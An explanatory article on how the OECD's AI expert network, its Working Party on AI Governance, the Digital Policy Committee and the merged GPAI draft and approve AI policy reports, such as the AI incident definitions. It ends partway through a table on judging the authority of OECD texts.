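# The OECD's AI Expert Network and Its Working Party on AI Governance: Who Advises, Who Decides

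## What the Working Party and the expert network are

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries that works on economic and social policy. Its Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) is an official body in which government delegates oversee its work on AI policy. The OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) is an informal network of volunteers from government, business, academia, trade unions and civil society who advise on that work. Both groups exist largely to help governments apply the OECD AI Principles, a formal but not legally binding standard that OECD countries adopted in May 2019.

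The Working Party grew out of the network, and the two groups share staff, subject matter and some participants, so an outsider can easily mistake a text by the experts for one by the governments.

### The chain of bodies

The OECD Council is the organisation's highest body, where ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission take its decisions. The Council oversees committees in which countries share experience, review policy and propose solutions. Each committee has one or more working parties for particular subjects. The OECD described this structure in a 2023 note on its expert group on AI futures.

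The committee responsible for AI is the Digital Policy Committee (DPC), whose delegates come from member and partner countries. A Council resolution of 1 April 1982 set it up as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. After further name changes, it was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) until 2024, so "CDEP" in older reports and "DPC" in newer ones refer to the same committee. The Working Party sits directly below it.

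The Secretariat, the OECD's staff, serves the bodies at every level. The staff responsible for AI belong to the Digital Economy Policy Division of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. They do the analysis for the committee and the Working Party, and they run the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website with data on AI and a database of national AI policies. They also coordinate ONE AI, which is one reason the network can look from outside like another level of the hierarchy.

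The expert groups in the OECD's AI network only give advice. The main source on the network's status is the terms of reference for its participants, which the OECD (2024) posted on 17 July 2024 and still offered for download in March 2026. Under those terms, the expert groups "are not official bodies of the OECD", and the rules for official bodies do not apply to them.

### How the network and the Working Party came about

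In 2018 CDEP formed a temporary expert group, with members from governments and other stakeholders, to scope the future AI Principles. The committee liked the result and agreed in July 2019 to create a standing but informal network to help deliver its AI work programme. That network, ONE AI, first met on 26 and 27 February 2020 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. According to the OECD's (2020) record of that meeting, the network then had representatives from 30 countries and the European Commission, as well as from business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank also sent people. Three subgroups were to continue working between meetings and propose reports to CDEP by the end of the year.

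One of the network's groups, which ran from February 2020 to March 2022, worked on national AI policies. In June 2021 it published a report on how countries were carrying out the five recommendations to governments in the AI Principles. In early 2022 (March, according to an OECD timeline), CDEP turned this group into the Working Party, which the timeline calls the "first official Working Party on AI Governance". The other groups stayed informal. Wyckoff's slides dated 22 March 2022, *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, list "1 formal working party, 3 expert groups", with the three groups in a supporting role. These groups covered AI classification and risk, tools and accountability, and computing capacity.

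The number and titles of the expert groups have kept changing. In 2023 there were four, on risk and accountability, incidents, compute and climate, and AI futures. By June 2024 there were six, including new groups on data and privacy and on an AI index. A concept note (GPAI, 2024) lists the six and describes the merger between the OECD's AI work and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), until then a separate intergovernmental initiative.

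### Two groups with the name "AIGO"

The abbreviation AIGO can confuse anyone who reads OECD documents from different years, because it has been used for both the Working Party and the temporary group of 2018. The temporary group's member list, which the OECD still keeps online, is titled "List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)". The record of ONE AI's first meeting also refers to "the first AI Group of experts (AIGO)". That group had finished its scoping work by February 2019, and the Working Party did not exist for another three years.

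The date of a document usually shows which body "AIGO" means. In texts from before 2022, it means the 2018 expert group. From March 2022 onwards, it normally means the Working Party, unless the passage is about the origins of the AI Principles. Even insiders sometimes misuse the term. An annex to GPAI's June 2024 concept note refers to the "AIGO and GPAI Expert communities", although the body of the note makes clear that the experts on the OECD side are those of ONE AI.

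The names "ONE AI" and "the OECD.AI Network of Experts" both refer to the network, and "OECD.AI expert groups" refers to its parts.

### Delegates direct, experts advise

OECD governments nominate the members of the Working Party, who are mainly officials responsible for national AI policy. According to the OECD's current page on the Working Party, its task is to oversee and direct the DPC's work programme on AI policy and governance. The programme includes analysis of national AI policies from design to evaluation, AI impact assessment, work on trustworthy and accountable AI, and foresight. The Working Party also supervises the Observatory's measurement and data work, supports the implementation of OECD standards on AI, develops tools and guidance, and works with countries outside the OECD.

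Like other OECD bodies, the Working Party has a Bureau, a smaller group of delegations that helps the chair steer its work. In June 2024 the Slovak Republic held the chair through Juraj Čorba, a digital regulation expert at its informatisation ministry. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba* speaker page for a December 2024 event still listed him as chair. In June 2024 GPAI listed the other Bureau members as Canada, Colombia, the European Union, Germany, Israel, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Slovenia, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

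A submission to the United Nations shows what official standing means in practice. In early 2024 a UN advisory body on AI asked for comments on its interim report, and the Working Party and its Secretariat drafted a reply, *OECD Input to the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the submission, the Working Party "considered" the text, a weaker term than "approved", at its meetings on 29 February and 26 March. The OECD (2024) then sent it to the UN as its own input. The document mentions ONE AI only as one of the OECD's resources, "an informal group of AI experts".

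An expert group could not have sent such a reply on its own authority. Under the July 2024 terms, the expert groups do not make official decisions or issue official guidance on behalf of the OECD, and their participants do not represent the organisation or its Secretariat. The OECD encourages participants to promote the groups' work in public and on social media, provided they make clear that they do not represent the OECD.

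The OECD also does not pay the experts or the co-chairs who lead each group, and it does not normally cover their travel. Each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. The OECD puts the minimum commitment at roughly two and a half hours a month for experts and three to five hours for co-chairs. In that time a group can supply knowledge, comment on a draft and argue over it, but it can hardly write a long report by itself. Under the terms, the Secretariat does the drafting.

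Under its terms, the Working Party is to act as the "conduit" through which the remaining expert groups, those that stayed informal when CDEP promoted the one on national policies, feed into the OECD's work programme. In 2020, the network's subgroups were to report directly to CDEP, which deals with all kinds of digital policy. Since 2022, the Working Party, a body of AI officials, has sat between them, and expert work is supposed to reach the programme through it.

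Co-chairs may present their expert group's work to the DPC as well as to the Working Party. Where a subject overlaps with another field, the Working Party's Secretariat can manage an expert group jointly with another OECD body, whose members may then nominate experts too. The term "conduit" describes how findings reach the OECD, but does not specify who approves a report. An expert group's finding is advice until a body of delegates takes it up, which makes it part of the OECD's official work.

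### How people get into the network

Most experts arrive by nomination. Governments can put people forward, and so can the European Commission and the four stakeholder groups that the DPC recognises:

- Business at OECD (BIAC), for companies and employers
- the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC)
- the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC)
- the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), for the technical community

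These four also take part in the Working Party, so both it and the network include business and civil society. The difference is that a representative of BIAC or TUAC speaks for a recognised constituency in the Working Party, whereas members of an expert group contribute their own knowledge.

Each OECD member country may nominate up to two experts per group as members. The co-chairs and the Secretariat may invite a partner country to do the same. Stakeholder groups can likewise appoint up to two members, and anyone they add beyond that joins as an observer. Members and observers have practically the same role, though members may get priority when a meeting room is too small.

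The delegation sends a nominee's qualifications to the Secretariat, which passes them to the co-chairs of the relevant group. The co-chairs decide whether to invite the nominee. The Secretariat selects the co-chairs in consultation with member countries and relevant experts, so governments have more influence over who is nominated than over who is invited.

Co-chairs or the Secretariat can also invite people directly, without a nomination, for their specialised knowledge or to correct an imbalance between disciplines, sectors, regions or genders. The 2018 expert group already worked this way. Its list of 55 members included 13 "invited experts", among them Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind.

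Membership lasts one year. Near the end of each year, the OECD asks experts whether they want to continue, and the co-chairs, in agreement with the Secretariat, renew those who have attended and contributed and whose expertise the group still needs. National and stakeholder delegations can recommend renewal or propose someone else. Membership is usually tied to an expert's job, so an expert who changes employer must inform the Secretariat and the nominating body, which may send a replacement. Under GPAI's concept note, which provides for merging ONE AI with GPAI's own experts, participation would have no time limit. The OECD's terms, which appeared three weeks after the note, kept the one-year period.

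### Where the line blurs

Many members of the expert network are government officials, although formally the Working Party is the body for officials and the network is the body for experts. The OECD notes that network members from national governments often coordinate, design and implement their country's AI strategy, and it describes the Working Party's delegates in similar terms. The same governments nominate both the delegates and these network members.

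The OECD's AI expert groups have included government officials from the start. Wonki Min, who chaired the 2018 expert group, was a Korean vice-minister and also chaired CDEP, the committee that had set the group up. Of the group's 55 listed members, 33 represented a country or the European Commission, though not all of them were civil servants. Japan, for example, sent two professors. When the expert network, ONE AI, first met in 2020, its chair was Adam Murray of the US State Department, who was also the US delegate to CDEP, the committee to which the network's subgroups would propose reports.

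The pattern continued after 2022. Michael Schönstein, a German government official who had sat in the 2018 group, became one of three co-chairs of the expert group on AI futures, alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Čorba's profile on the OECD website lists him as a member of the Working Party and of the expert groups on AI futures and on risk and accountability.

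The 2024 terms do not bar a person from holding both kinds of seat, but they set different duties for each. Participants in an expert group are to exercise their judgment irrespective of their own interests and those of the entity that appointed them, while an official in the Working Party speaks for a government. An official's name on an expert group's list is therefore no evidence that the official's government agreed to the group's conclusions, even if the official later sat among the delegates who discussed them. A civil servant may still find it hard to set the ministry's interests aside for a 90-minute video call, so the drafts probably reflect some of what governments will and will not accept well before any delegate has to take a position on them.

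## How an expert group's draft becomes an OECD publication

Until the merger with GPAI in July 2024, a report that began in an expert group normally needed the approval of the Digital Policy Committee before the OECD published it. The experts discussed the drafts, the Secretariat wrote them and the Working Party reviewed them, but the committee decided whether the text could appear. The steps came in roughly this order:

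1. The subject finds a place in the committee's work programme on AI. Because the Working Party directs that programme, government officials have the main say over what the OECD studies.
2. The expert group discusses the subject. The Secretariat prepares each agenda with the group's co-chairs, and experts may suggest items and guest speakers.
3. The Secretariat drafts the report and collects the experts' comments.
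4. The Secretariat presents the draft to the Working Party, sometimes with a co-chair. Delegates comment, and the Secretariat revises the text.
5. The Digital Policy Committee approves the report and declassifies it, either at a meeting or by written procedure.
6. The Secretariat prepares the report for publication, and the OECD issues it, for example in its series *OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers*.

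Steps 2 to 4 often overlap. A draft can reach the Working Party while the experts are still arguing over it, and then go back to them.

### Consensus among experts

The co-chairs of an expert group aim for full consensus, which the OECD's terms of reference for participants define as nobody speaking against a text at the group's last meetings or through its official channels. An expert who doesn't object therefore counts as agreeing, even if they missed the meetings and didn't read the emails.

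If some experts object, the co-chairs can accept rough consensus, in which only a minority disagrees and "a broad majority of participants (at least 50% plus 1)" agrees. In a group of 40, a split of 21 to 19 would meet the numerical threshold, though few people would call it a broad majority. "Participants" includes observers as well as members, so an observer's objection counts as much as a member's. There is no fixed quorum, and the co-chairs judge at the start of each meeting whether enough people are present.

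Sometimes a group reaches neither kind of consensus. The terms allow for this because disagreement can itself be of interest. The Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report if it describes neutrally and factually what the experts discussed and where they failed to agree. A report can therefore go ahead without the backing of a divided expert group.

Once a comment period has closed, the group should reopen a question only if there is consensus to do so in light of new information. For volunteers who meet every six to eight weeks, this rule probably matters as much as the definitions of consensus, because an expert who misses the deadline has little chance of changing the text later. In return, the Secretariat is supposed to write drafts that accurately reflect the group's "deliberations and choices". The terms do not require it to take a text back to the experts after government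 delegates have changed it.

### Agreement among governments

OECD decisions and recommendations require the mutual agreement of all member governments, unless the members have unanimously agreed to proceed differently in a special case. One government can therefore block a decision or recommendation that all the others support.

The release of an expert group's report, which is not a formal OECD act, depends on the rules for restricted documents in the OECD's *Council Resolution on the Classification and Declassification of Information* (2008). The Council adopted the resolution in July 1997 and amended it in April 2007. It sets two levels of restriction, "Confidential" and the much more common "For Official Use", which means that readers should pass the document on only for official purposes. The directorate that prepares a paper chooses the marking. Guidelines attached to the resolution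 describe "For Official Use" as the likely choice for most OECD analysis of member countries' policies. They also allow the OECD to consult academics, companies and NGOs on papers with this marking.

Committees that report directly to the Council decide whether to lift the restriction on their own papers and those of their working parties. The approval line at the front of an OECD paper on AI therefore names the Digital Policy Committee (CDEP in older papers), even when the Working Party did nearly all of the reviewing. Only the Council can lift the restriction on a paper that supports a draft legal act it is to adopt.

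If one or more members object to declassifying a document, it goes back to the committee. If the committee cannot settle the matter, the Secretary-General or any member country can refer it to the Council. The resolution sets no voting threshold for a majority to override the objectors. In an expert group, by contrast, the co-chairs can note that a minority disagrees and continue.

Under the guidelines, governments can let the public see a paper without endorsing it as reflecting their views. The committee does this by asking the Secretary-General to declassify the paper. The Secretary-General can also release material prepared on his or her own authority without asking a committee. Delegates have therefore not always approved a paper that the OECD has released, so the wording of the approval line matters. Publication is a further step, because the OECD does not have to distribute a document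 once it is declassified.

Under the guidelines, committees should declassify papers during or soon after the meetings at which they finish discussing them. The guidelines suggest "regular and systematic use of written procedure" as the most convenient way to do this. The Secretariat sends delegates the text and a deadline, and they respond by correspondence.

Approval by written procedure can mean simply that nobody replied. According to the cover page of the June 2024 concept note on the merger, GPAI's Executive Council approved the note on 26 June and gave the Ministerial Council until 28 June to comment. If no comments arrived by then, the note would count as approved. Two days is very little time for ministries in more than two dozen countries, though officials had been discussing versions of the plan since March. GPAI was still separate from the OECD, whose own committees may not have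 treated silence the same way. Still, the example shows why approval by written procedure is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since a government that never read the text can be counted the same way as one that supported it.

### The three papers on AI incidents

Between 2023 and 2025 the OECD published three papers on AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm. They are examples of the procedure, which was changing by the time of the last paper.

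*Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) collected the definitions of "incident", "hazard" and similar terms found in existing standards and laws. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) then proposed definitions for AI. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. It drew these from 88 criteria in four existing systems, keeping those that appeared in at least three of the four and adding others that supplied essential details.

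| | Discussion by experts | Discussion by the Working Party | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocktaking paper | Workshops, July to October 2022; meetings in March, April and June 2023 | April and July 2023 | CDEP, 12 October 2023 |
| Definitions paper | The same workshops; meetings in March, April, June, August and November 2023 and February 2024 | November 2022; April, July and November 2023; February 2024 | Digital Policy Committee, by written procedure, 14 March 2024 |
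| Reporting framework | February, April, June and October 2024 | June 2024 | GPAI, by written procedure, 13 December 2024 |

The work began before the OECD formally set up the expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. In July and August 2022 the OECD held two informal workshops on a "strawman" definition, a rough first version meant to attract criticism. In November the Secretariat took a concept note with a working definition to government delegates at the Working Party's second meeting. The expert group's task was therefore partly to improve a text that the Secretariat had put before both bodies.

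All the named authors were OECD staff, as the terms of reference suggest. But Perset and Aranda thank an outside expert, Kevin Paeth of UL Research Institutes, for "initial research, stocktaking and drafting" on the definitions paper.

The working definition of November 2022 described an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. The 2024 version also covers malfunctions, harm that an AI system causes indirectly, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to communities, and breaches of laws protecting labour and intellectual property rights. Perset and Aranda trace the new wording to the concept note, to the definition of a serious incident then proposed for the EU's AI Act, and to discussions in the Working Party and the expert group.

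Some of the explanatory notes look like the result of bargaining between countries. For example, harm to democratic processes can fall under critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as critical infrastructure, and under harm to communities elsewhere. Another note lets each jurisdiction decide what makes an incident "serious". An expert group could have come up with either provision, but both address difficulties that a government delegate would be expected to raise.

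When the committee approved the definitions paper, the heading above each definition still included the word "draft". The reporting framework repeats the definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard without that word, and the OECD's *AI Incidents* page now presents them as part of "a shared definition of incidents and monitoring framework". The definitions have been approved twice, each time as part of a longer report rather than as a standard in their own right.

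#### How long it took

The reporting framework took about ten months from the first expert discussion in February 2024 to approval in December. The definitions paper took about 20 months from the first workshops, or five months from the approval of the stocktaking paper. The whole sequence, from the July 2022 workshops to the framework's approval, lasted 29 months.

Formal approval took little of this time. The Working Party last discussed the definitions paper in February 2024, and the committee approved it by correspondence on 14 March. Delegates last discussed the reporting framework a month before its approval, at the first Plenary on 12 and 13 November 2024, according to the record of GPAI's December Council meeting (GPAI, 2025).

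Publication could take longer than approval. The web page for the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023) gives a release date of 27 October 2023, 15 days after the committee's decision. The catalogue entry for the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) gives 6 May 2024, 53 days after approval, and the final reporting framework is dated 3 March 2025, 80 days after approval. The date when governments agreed to a text is therefore the one in the foreword's approval line, not the one on the cover.

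#### A different body at the end

The stocktaking and definitions papers went to the same committee, which changed its name between the two decisions. The reporting framework went to GPAI instead. The Working Party discussed it in June 2024, a month before the merger, and the experts returned to it in October. GPAI's Plenary, the main working body of the merged partnership, discussed it in November, and GPAI approved and declassified it in December.

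The document codes reflect the change. The definitions paper's code, DSTI/CDEP/AIGO(2023)10/FINAL, lists the directorate, the committee and the Working Party, in that order. The reporting framework's code is DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2024)5/FINAL. The committee's name still appears in that code and on the cover, but only GPAI appears in the approval line, so a reader who looked only at the cover could easily credit the decision to the wrong body.

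#### Officials in the chair

Four co-chairs oversaw the reporting framework for the expert group: Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Mark Latonero of the US AI Safety Institute and Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Three of the four worked for public authorities. Latonero was at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy when the two earlier papers came out, and remained a co-chair after changing jobs.

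The European Union and the United States also had seats in the Working Party. Their officials could therefore influence the same text twice, as co-chairs of the expert group and as delegates reviewing its work. There is no sign that these co-chairs neglected their duty to set their employers' interests aside. But government officials took part from the start, so it would be wrong to describe the framework as the work of independent experts that governments only checked later.

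### What outsiders cannot trace

The forewords and acknowledgements of the three papers record in unusual detail who wrote, commented on and approved each text, and in which months each body discussed it. They do not record which changes delegates asked for, whether any government objected, or whether the experts reached full or only rough consensus.

The definition of an AI incident moved towards the wording of the EU's draft law while a European Commission official co-chaired the expert group, and the definitions paper thanks two more Commission officials for their feedback. The acknowledgements do not link any person to any amendment, so they do not show who proposed the change. The Commission may have pressed for it, but it is just as possible that other delegates wanted a definition compatible with the largest piece of AI legislation then under negotiation, or that the Secretariat proposed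 it to save everyone trouble.

Delegates and outside experts are harder to tell apart in the reporting framework than in its predecessors. In the definitions paper, Perset and Aranda list eight members of national delegations separately from most of the outside experts. In the framework, Perset and colleagues put delegates and experts into a single alphabetical list of 44 names, with Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, next to the US State Department. The list identifies many of the officials only by country, so it is unclear whether they spoke as delegates or as members of the expert group.

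Much of this silence follows from the OECD's rules. Its guidelines exclude records of discussions among member countries from wider consultation, even when the records are not confidential. Expert group participants may not share material without permission, and the Secretariat may publish summaries but may not attribute remarks to individuals without their consent. The OECD (2025) published such a summary of the AI futures group's meeting of 14 November 2024. The meeting came straight after two days of the GPAI Plenary, and GPAI delegates were welcome to take part. A delegate could therefore influence the experts' discussion without the comment being recorded as a government's position.

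Official bodies also leave names out. According to GPAI's record of its December 2024 Council meeting, the chair turned down a suggestion to mention UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in a ministerial declaration because members did not all agree. One delegation asked for more time to complete its internal approvals, and another submitted a written statement on how it understood the word "gender". The record ends with a list of everyone who led a delegation, but it does not identify who made the suggestion, the request or the statement.

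Earlier drafts would fill part of the gap. Under the Council's resolution, "For Official Use" documents lose their restriction automatically three years after the OECD first distributes them, unless a member country objects or the Secretary-General decides otherwise. That period ended by July 2026 for drafts with this marking that went to the Working Party in April and July 2023. Comparing them with the published papers would show when a phrase was added or removed. However, the OECD is not required to post them, and revised drafts seldom name the delegation that wanted a change.

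## Who approves expert work since the 2024 merger with the Global Partnership on AI

Since July 2024, GPAI, in which governments from inside and outside the OECD have an equal say, can approve reports that draw on the OECD's AI experts, but the Digital Policy Committee (DPC) still approves some of them. The merger plan covers only approval by GPAI, so it explains only part of what the OECD has published since.

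### What the merger set up

GPAI's secretariat was at the OECD before the merger, under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members failed to negotiate a new agreement, extended the old one by six months and asked a working group of 18 members to find a lasting arrangement. According to GPAI's concept note of June 2024, the group proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging GPAI with the OECD's AI work while keeping GPAI's name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the merger on 7 March 2024. Ministers announced it at a summit on 3 and 4 July, and annexed the concept note to GPAI's (2024) *New Delhi Declaration*.

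Under the note, the partnership has a governance layer for governments and an expert layer. The governance layer consists of three bodies:

- The Plenary takes the decisions. It meets at least twice a year, endorses the work programme and budget, admits new members, and approves and declassifies reports. It decides by consensus, either at a meeting or by written procedure.
- The Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions and meets more often, for example once a month. It cannot decide anything itself.
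- The GPAI Council brings ministers together about once a year. It sets the general direction, endorses the Plenary's decisions and usually issues a declaration.

The GPAI Council is easy to confuse with the OECD Council, which adopts Recommendations. The OECD Council also meets at ministerial level once a year, so a sentence that mentions "ministers" and "Council" can refer to either body. In pre-merger GPAI documents, "Council" can also mean the old Executive Council or Ministerial Council.

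One example of the GPAI Council's work is its meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, which ministers from Singapore and Korea co-chaired. According to GPAI's (2026) summary, participants welcomed two new members, heard about current projects and named their priorities, including more analysis of agentic AI (systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision). The summary records no decision on any individual report.

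Under the note, ONE AI and GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group were to merge into a single expert community. ONE AI's six expert groups were to join GPAI's four, which covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The community also includes three research centres, each funded by its own country, that already supported GPAI's experts: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and NICT in Tokyo.

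### The new route for a report

The note sets out these steps for a report, paper or technical framework:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline.
3. The Plenary comments on the outline, after any revision.
4. The Secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
5. The Plenary comments on the text or, if it is ready, approves and declassifies it.
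6. The Secretariat publishes it on GPAI's web page at the OECD, with both logos.

Before the merger, the Working Party reviewed drafts and the DPC approved them. The Plenary now does both. Governments also have two formal chances to comment on an outline before anyone writes the full report, so they can object to its angle before experts spend months on it. The Working Party sometimes discussed outlines too, but early comment is now a regular step.

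The experts gained a regular place in these discussions. Under the concept note, the co-chairs of the expert groups sit in the Steering Group, where they can propose projects and agenda items. They also attend the Plenary as observers, who can speak but have no part in the decision. The co-chairs can therefore influence what the partnership studies and how a paper starts out, but they cannot make the Plenary approve a text or stop it from doing so.

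It is unclear whether the co-chairs still have these seats. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* includes governments, business, civil society and the three centres in its current description of the Steering Group, but not the co-chairs. That list may be incomplete, since it also omits trade unions and the technical community and refers readers to the concept note for details.

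#### An equal say for countries outside the OECD

The merged partnership began with the 38 OECD countries, the European Union and six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries plus the EU, according to the OECD. All members take part "on an equal footing", which the concept note defines as no distinction between members in any discussion or decision. Senegal therefore has the same power as the United States to hold up a report in the Plenary.

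Members' equality has some limits in practice. The partnership approves its own budget, but that budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, and most of the money comes from OECD countries. Members that do not already contribute to the OECD's core budget pay €20,000 a year, compared with €54,000 in the old GPAI.

The Working Party's leading governments also had a strong position at the start. For the rest of 2024, the note gave Steering Group seats to the members of GPAI's old steering committee and of the Working Party's Bureau. The two bodies had 16 governments between them, counting the EU as one. Fourteen were Bureau members, and only India and Serbia came from outside the OECD. The Slovak Republic, which chaired the Working Party, was to co-chair the Plenary with India.

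#### Outputs that do not need approval

Some work that carries GPAI's name does not need the Plenary's approval. For workshops and other events, the Secretariat only has to inform the Plenary and later send it a summary. The Secretariat asks the Plenary for comments before launching databases and other online platforms.

The AI Policy Toolkit, a set of online resources for governments, appears to belong in this last category. Ministers listed it among GPAI's main projects in February 2026. The programme for *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2026), a side event at the OECD Council's ministerial meeting on 2 June, announced the first release as the "OECD/GPAI AI Policy Toolkit". The joint label identifies who was behind the project but is not evidence that the Plenary, the DPC or the OECD Council approved the contents.

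### Expert projects outside the work programme

Experts can also work on projects that the Plenary has not put in the work programme. An annex to the concept note sets out a separate process for these projects, intended for initiatives such as a proposed "Lab, Incubator, and Academy". The experts, often with one of the three centres, send a proposal to the Secretariat, which forwards it to the member governments. Governments have three weeks to comment on the project and on its use of an "affiliated brand", a separate visual identity.

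The Plenary does not approve the results, and the partnership's budget does not pay for them, so the experts have to find money elsewhere, for example from the centres' national funding. The annex gives governments a right to comment but does not mention a veto or what happens if a government objects. A determined government could probably still hinder a project, especially one that depended on public money.

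The affiliated brand is supposed to show a link with GPAI while setting these projects apart from approved work. These aims conflict, since a design that clearly shows the link makes it easier for a casual reader to miss the distinction. The three centres told the GPAI Council in February 2026 about their AI pilots, challenges and work with young people, but the Council's summary does not specify whether any of this used the affiliated brand. An expert project can still obtain the full GPAI brand if the Plenary reviews and approves it.

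### Which body approved the papers of 2025 and 2026

After the reporting framework for AI incidents, five more publications drew on the OECD's experts:

- The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025) deals mainly with "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters are available to the public.
- Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four scenarios, from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.
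- *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the Secretariat, compares definitions of AI agents. A trade publication, in PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, reported how the paper came about.
- The OECD's (2026) *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* helps businesses to identify and deal with harm from AI.
- The OECD's (2026) technical paper on the OECD.AI Index proposes a way to measure countries' AI capabilities and their progress in carrying out the AI Principles.

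| Publication | Part played by experts | Part played by delegates |
|---|---|---|
| AI openness, August 2025 | Network members commented | Working Party discussed it in November 2023 and June 2024; GPAI discussed it in December 2024 and approved it by written procedure on 25 June 2025 |
| AI trajectories, February 2026 | Expert group on AI futures commented | Nine delegations commented; no approval line |
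| Agentic AI, February 2026 | More than 190 experts attended a workshop | Plenary discussed it in November 2025; 16 delegations commented |
| Due diligence guidance, February 2026 | Expert group on risk and accountability supplied the basis | DPC and Investment Committee approved it on 26 January 2026 |
| AI index, February 2026 | Expert group on the AI index supplied the basis | Working Party and DPC discussed it |

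The openness paper, like the incident framework, moved from one body to another before approval. The Working Party saw the outline, and GPAI approved the paper 19 months later. The approval line names only "GPAI", but under the concept note this should mean the Plenary. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at Oxford University, drafted the first version before three OECD staff members took over.

The trajectories paper has a GPAI document code, DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2025)/13/FINAL, and its acknowledgements thank GPAI delegates for their comments. But it is a working paper with no approval line, and according to a notice at the front, it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or of "OECD or GPAI member countries". A GPAI code therefore shows that a paper belongs to GPAI's files but does not show that GPAI approved it. Signing the paper as individuals may also have spared Hobbs and colleagues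 a long negotiation, since 46 countries and the EU would find it hard to agree on whether AI could broadly surpass human abilities by 2030.

The paper on agentic AI probably has the same status. The OECD's catalogue lists it as a working paper, and PPC Land mentions a discussion in the Plenary but no approval. That was the fourth Plenary, held only a year after the first, so the body has met more often than the minimum of twice a year. Saudi Arabia commented on both working papers, although it joined GPAI only in the month they came out. The OECD may invite countries to GPAI meetings while it considers their applications, which would explain Saudi Arabia's comments.

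#### Why some expert work still goes to the DPC

The due diligence guidance came from the same expert network and was approved 18 months after the merger, but GPAI does not appear in the approval line. The expert group that worked on it had more than 100 members from government, business, civil society and trade unions. According to the OECD, two of its committees oversaw the project, the DPC through the Working Party and the Investment Committee through its own working party on responsible business conduct.

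The guidance may have gone to the DPC for approval because OECD ministers had given that OECD committee the task. In May 2024 the OECD Council met at ministerial level and revised the AI Principles. According to the guidance's published foreword, ministers at that meeting told the DPC to develop practical guidance through the Working Party. The index, which measures progress on an OECD Recommendation, also stayed with the Working Party and the DPC.

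The concept note contains no rule for dividing subjects between GPAI and the DPC, and two examples are too few to establish one. Work with another OECD committee may be a further reason to use the older route. On 20 November 2025, for instance, the DPC and the OECD's industry committee both approved a joint paper, DSTI/DPC/CIIE(2025)1/FINAL (OECD, 2025). They did not need to involve GPAI because they can already declassify their own papers.

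### The Working Party and the expert network since the merger

The concept note does not abolish the Working Party. One of its footnotes states that countries taking part in both GPAI and the Working Party are to pay only the GPAI fee. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), which are the experts' terms of reference, came out two weeks after the New Delhi summit and kept the Working Party as the experts' "conduit". The DPC has renewed ONE AI's mandate every year, according to the same guidelines.

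In July 2026 the OECD still described ONE AI as an advisory group to the Working Party. Yet the OECD's description of GPAI presents a community of "over 500 AI specialists" as GPAI's own experts. Taken literally, the two descriptions mean that the experts advise two different bodies.

The expert groups have merged more slowly than the governing bodies. They were expected to resume meeting in September 2024, according to the note. By November the OECD was using the name "OECD-GPAI Expert Community", but in March 2025 the expert group on AI futures met under its old name and discussed plans for work on agentic AI (OECD, 2025). In November 2025 a notice on the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents* page still described ONE AI and GPAI's experts as "forming a new expert community", and in February 2026 Hobbs and colleagues still thanked the "OECD.AI network of experts". The most likely explanation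 is that the OECD draws on one pool of experts for both GPAI and the Working Party, and has not settled on a name for it.

There is less evidence about whether the Working Party still meets. The openness paper and the incident framework both last went before it in June 2024, before the merger. The best evidence of later activity is in the foreword to the AI index, where the OECD states that the Secretariat prepared the index under the Working Party's aegis and that delegates discussed it and its earlier versions at meetings of the Working Party and the DPC. The index came out in February 2026, so the Working Party probably met at least once after July 2024. It is unclear how often it meets, or whether its delegates are largely the same people who attend the Plenary.

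The working party's formal powers have changed less than its workload. It still directs the DPC's work on AI and reviews drafts before they go to the committee, as it did for the index, but reports in GPAI's programme now go to the Plenary instead.

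## How to judge the authority of an OECD text on AI

An OECD text on AI carries the authority of the people or the body that agreed to it, and its opening pages usually show who they were. From least authority to most, the common kinds of text are:

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or meeting summary | The authors of the post; for a summary, the Secretariat as note-taker | A disclaimer at the end of a post; "Chatham House Rule" in a summary |
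| Working paper | The named authors | A notice at the front that the paper does not represent official views |
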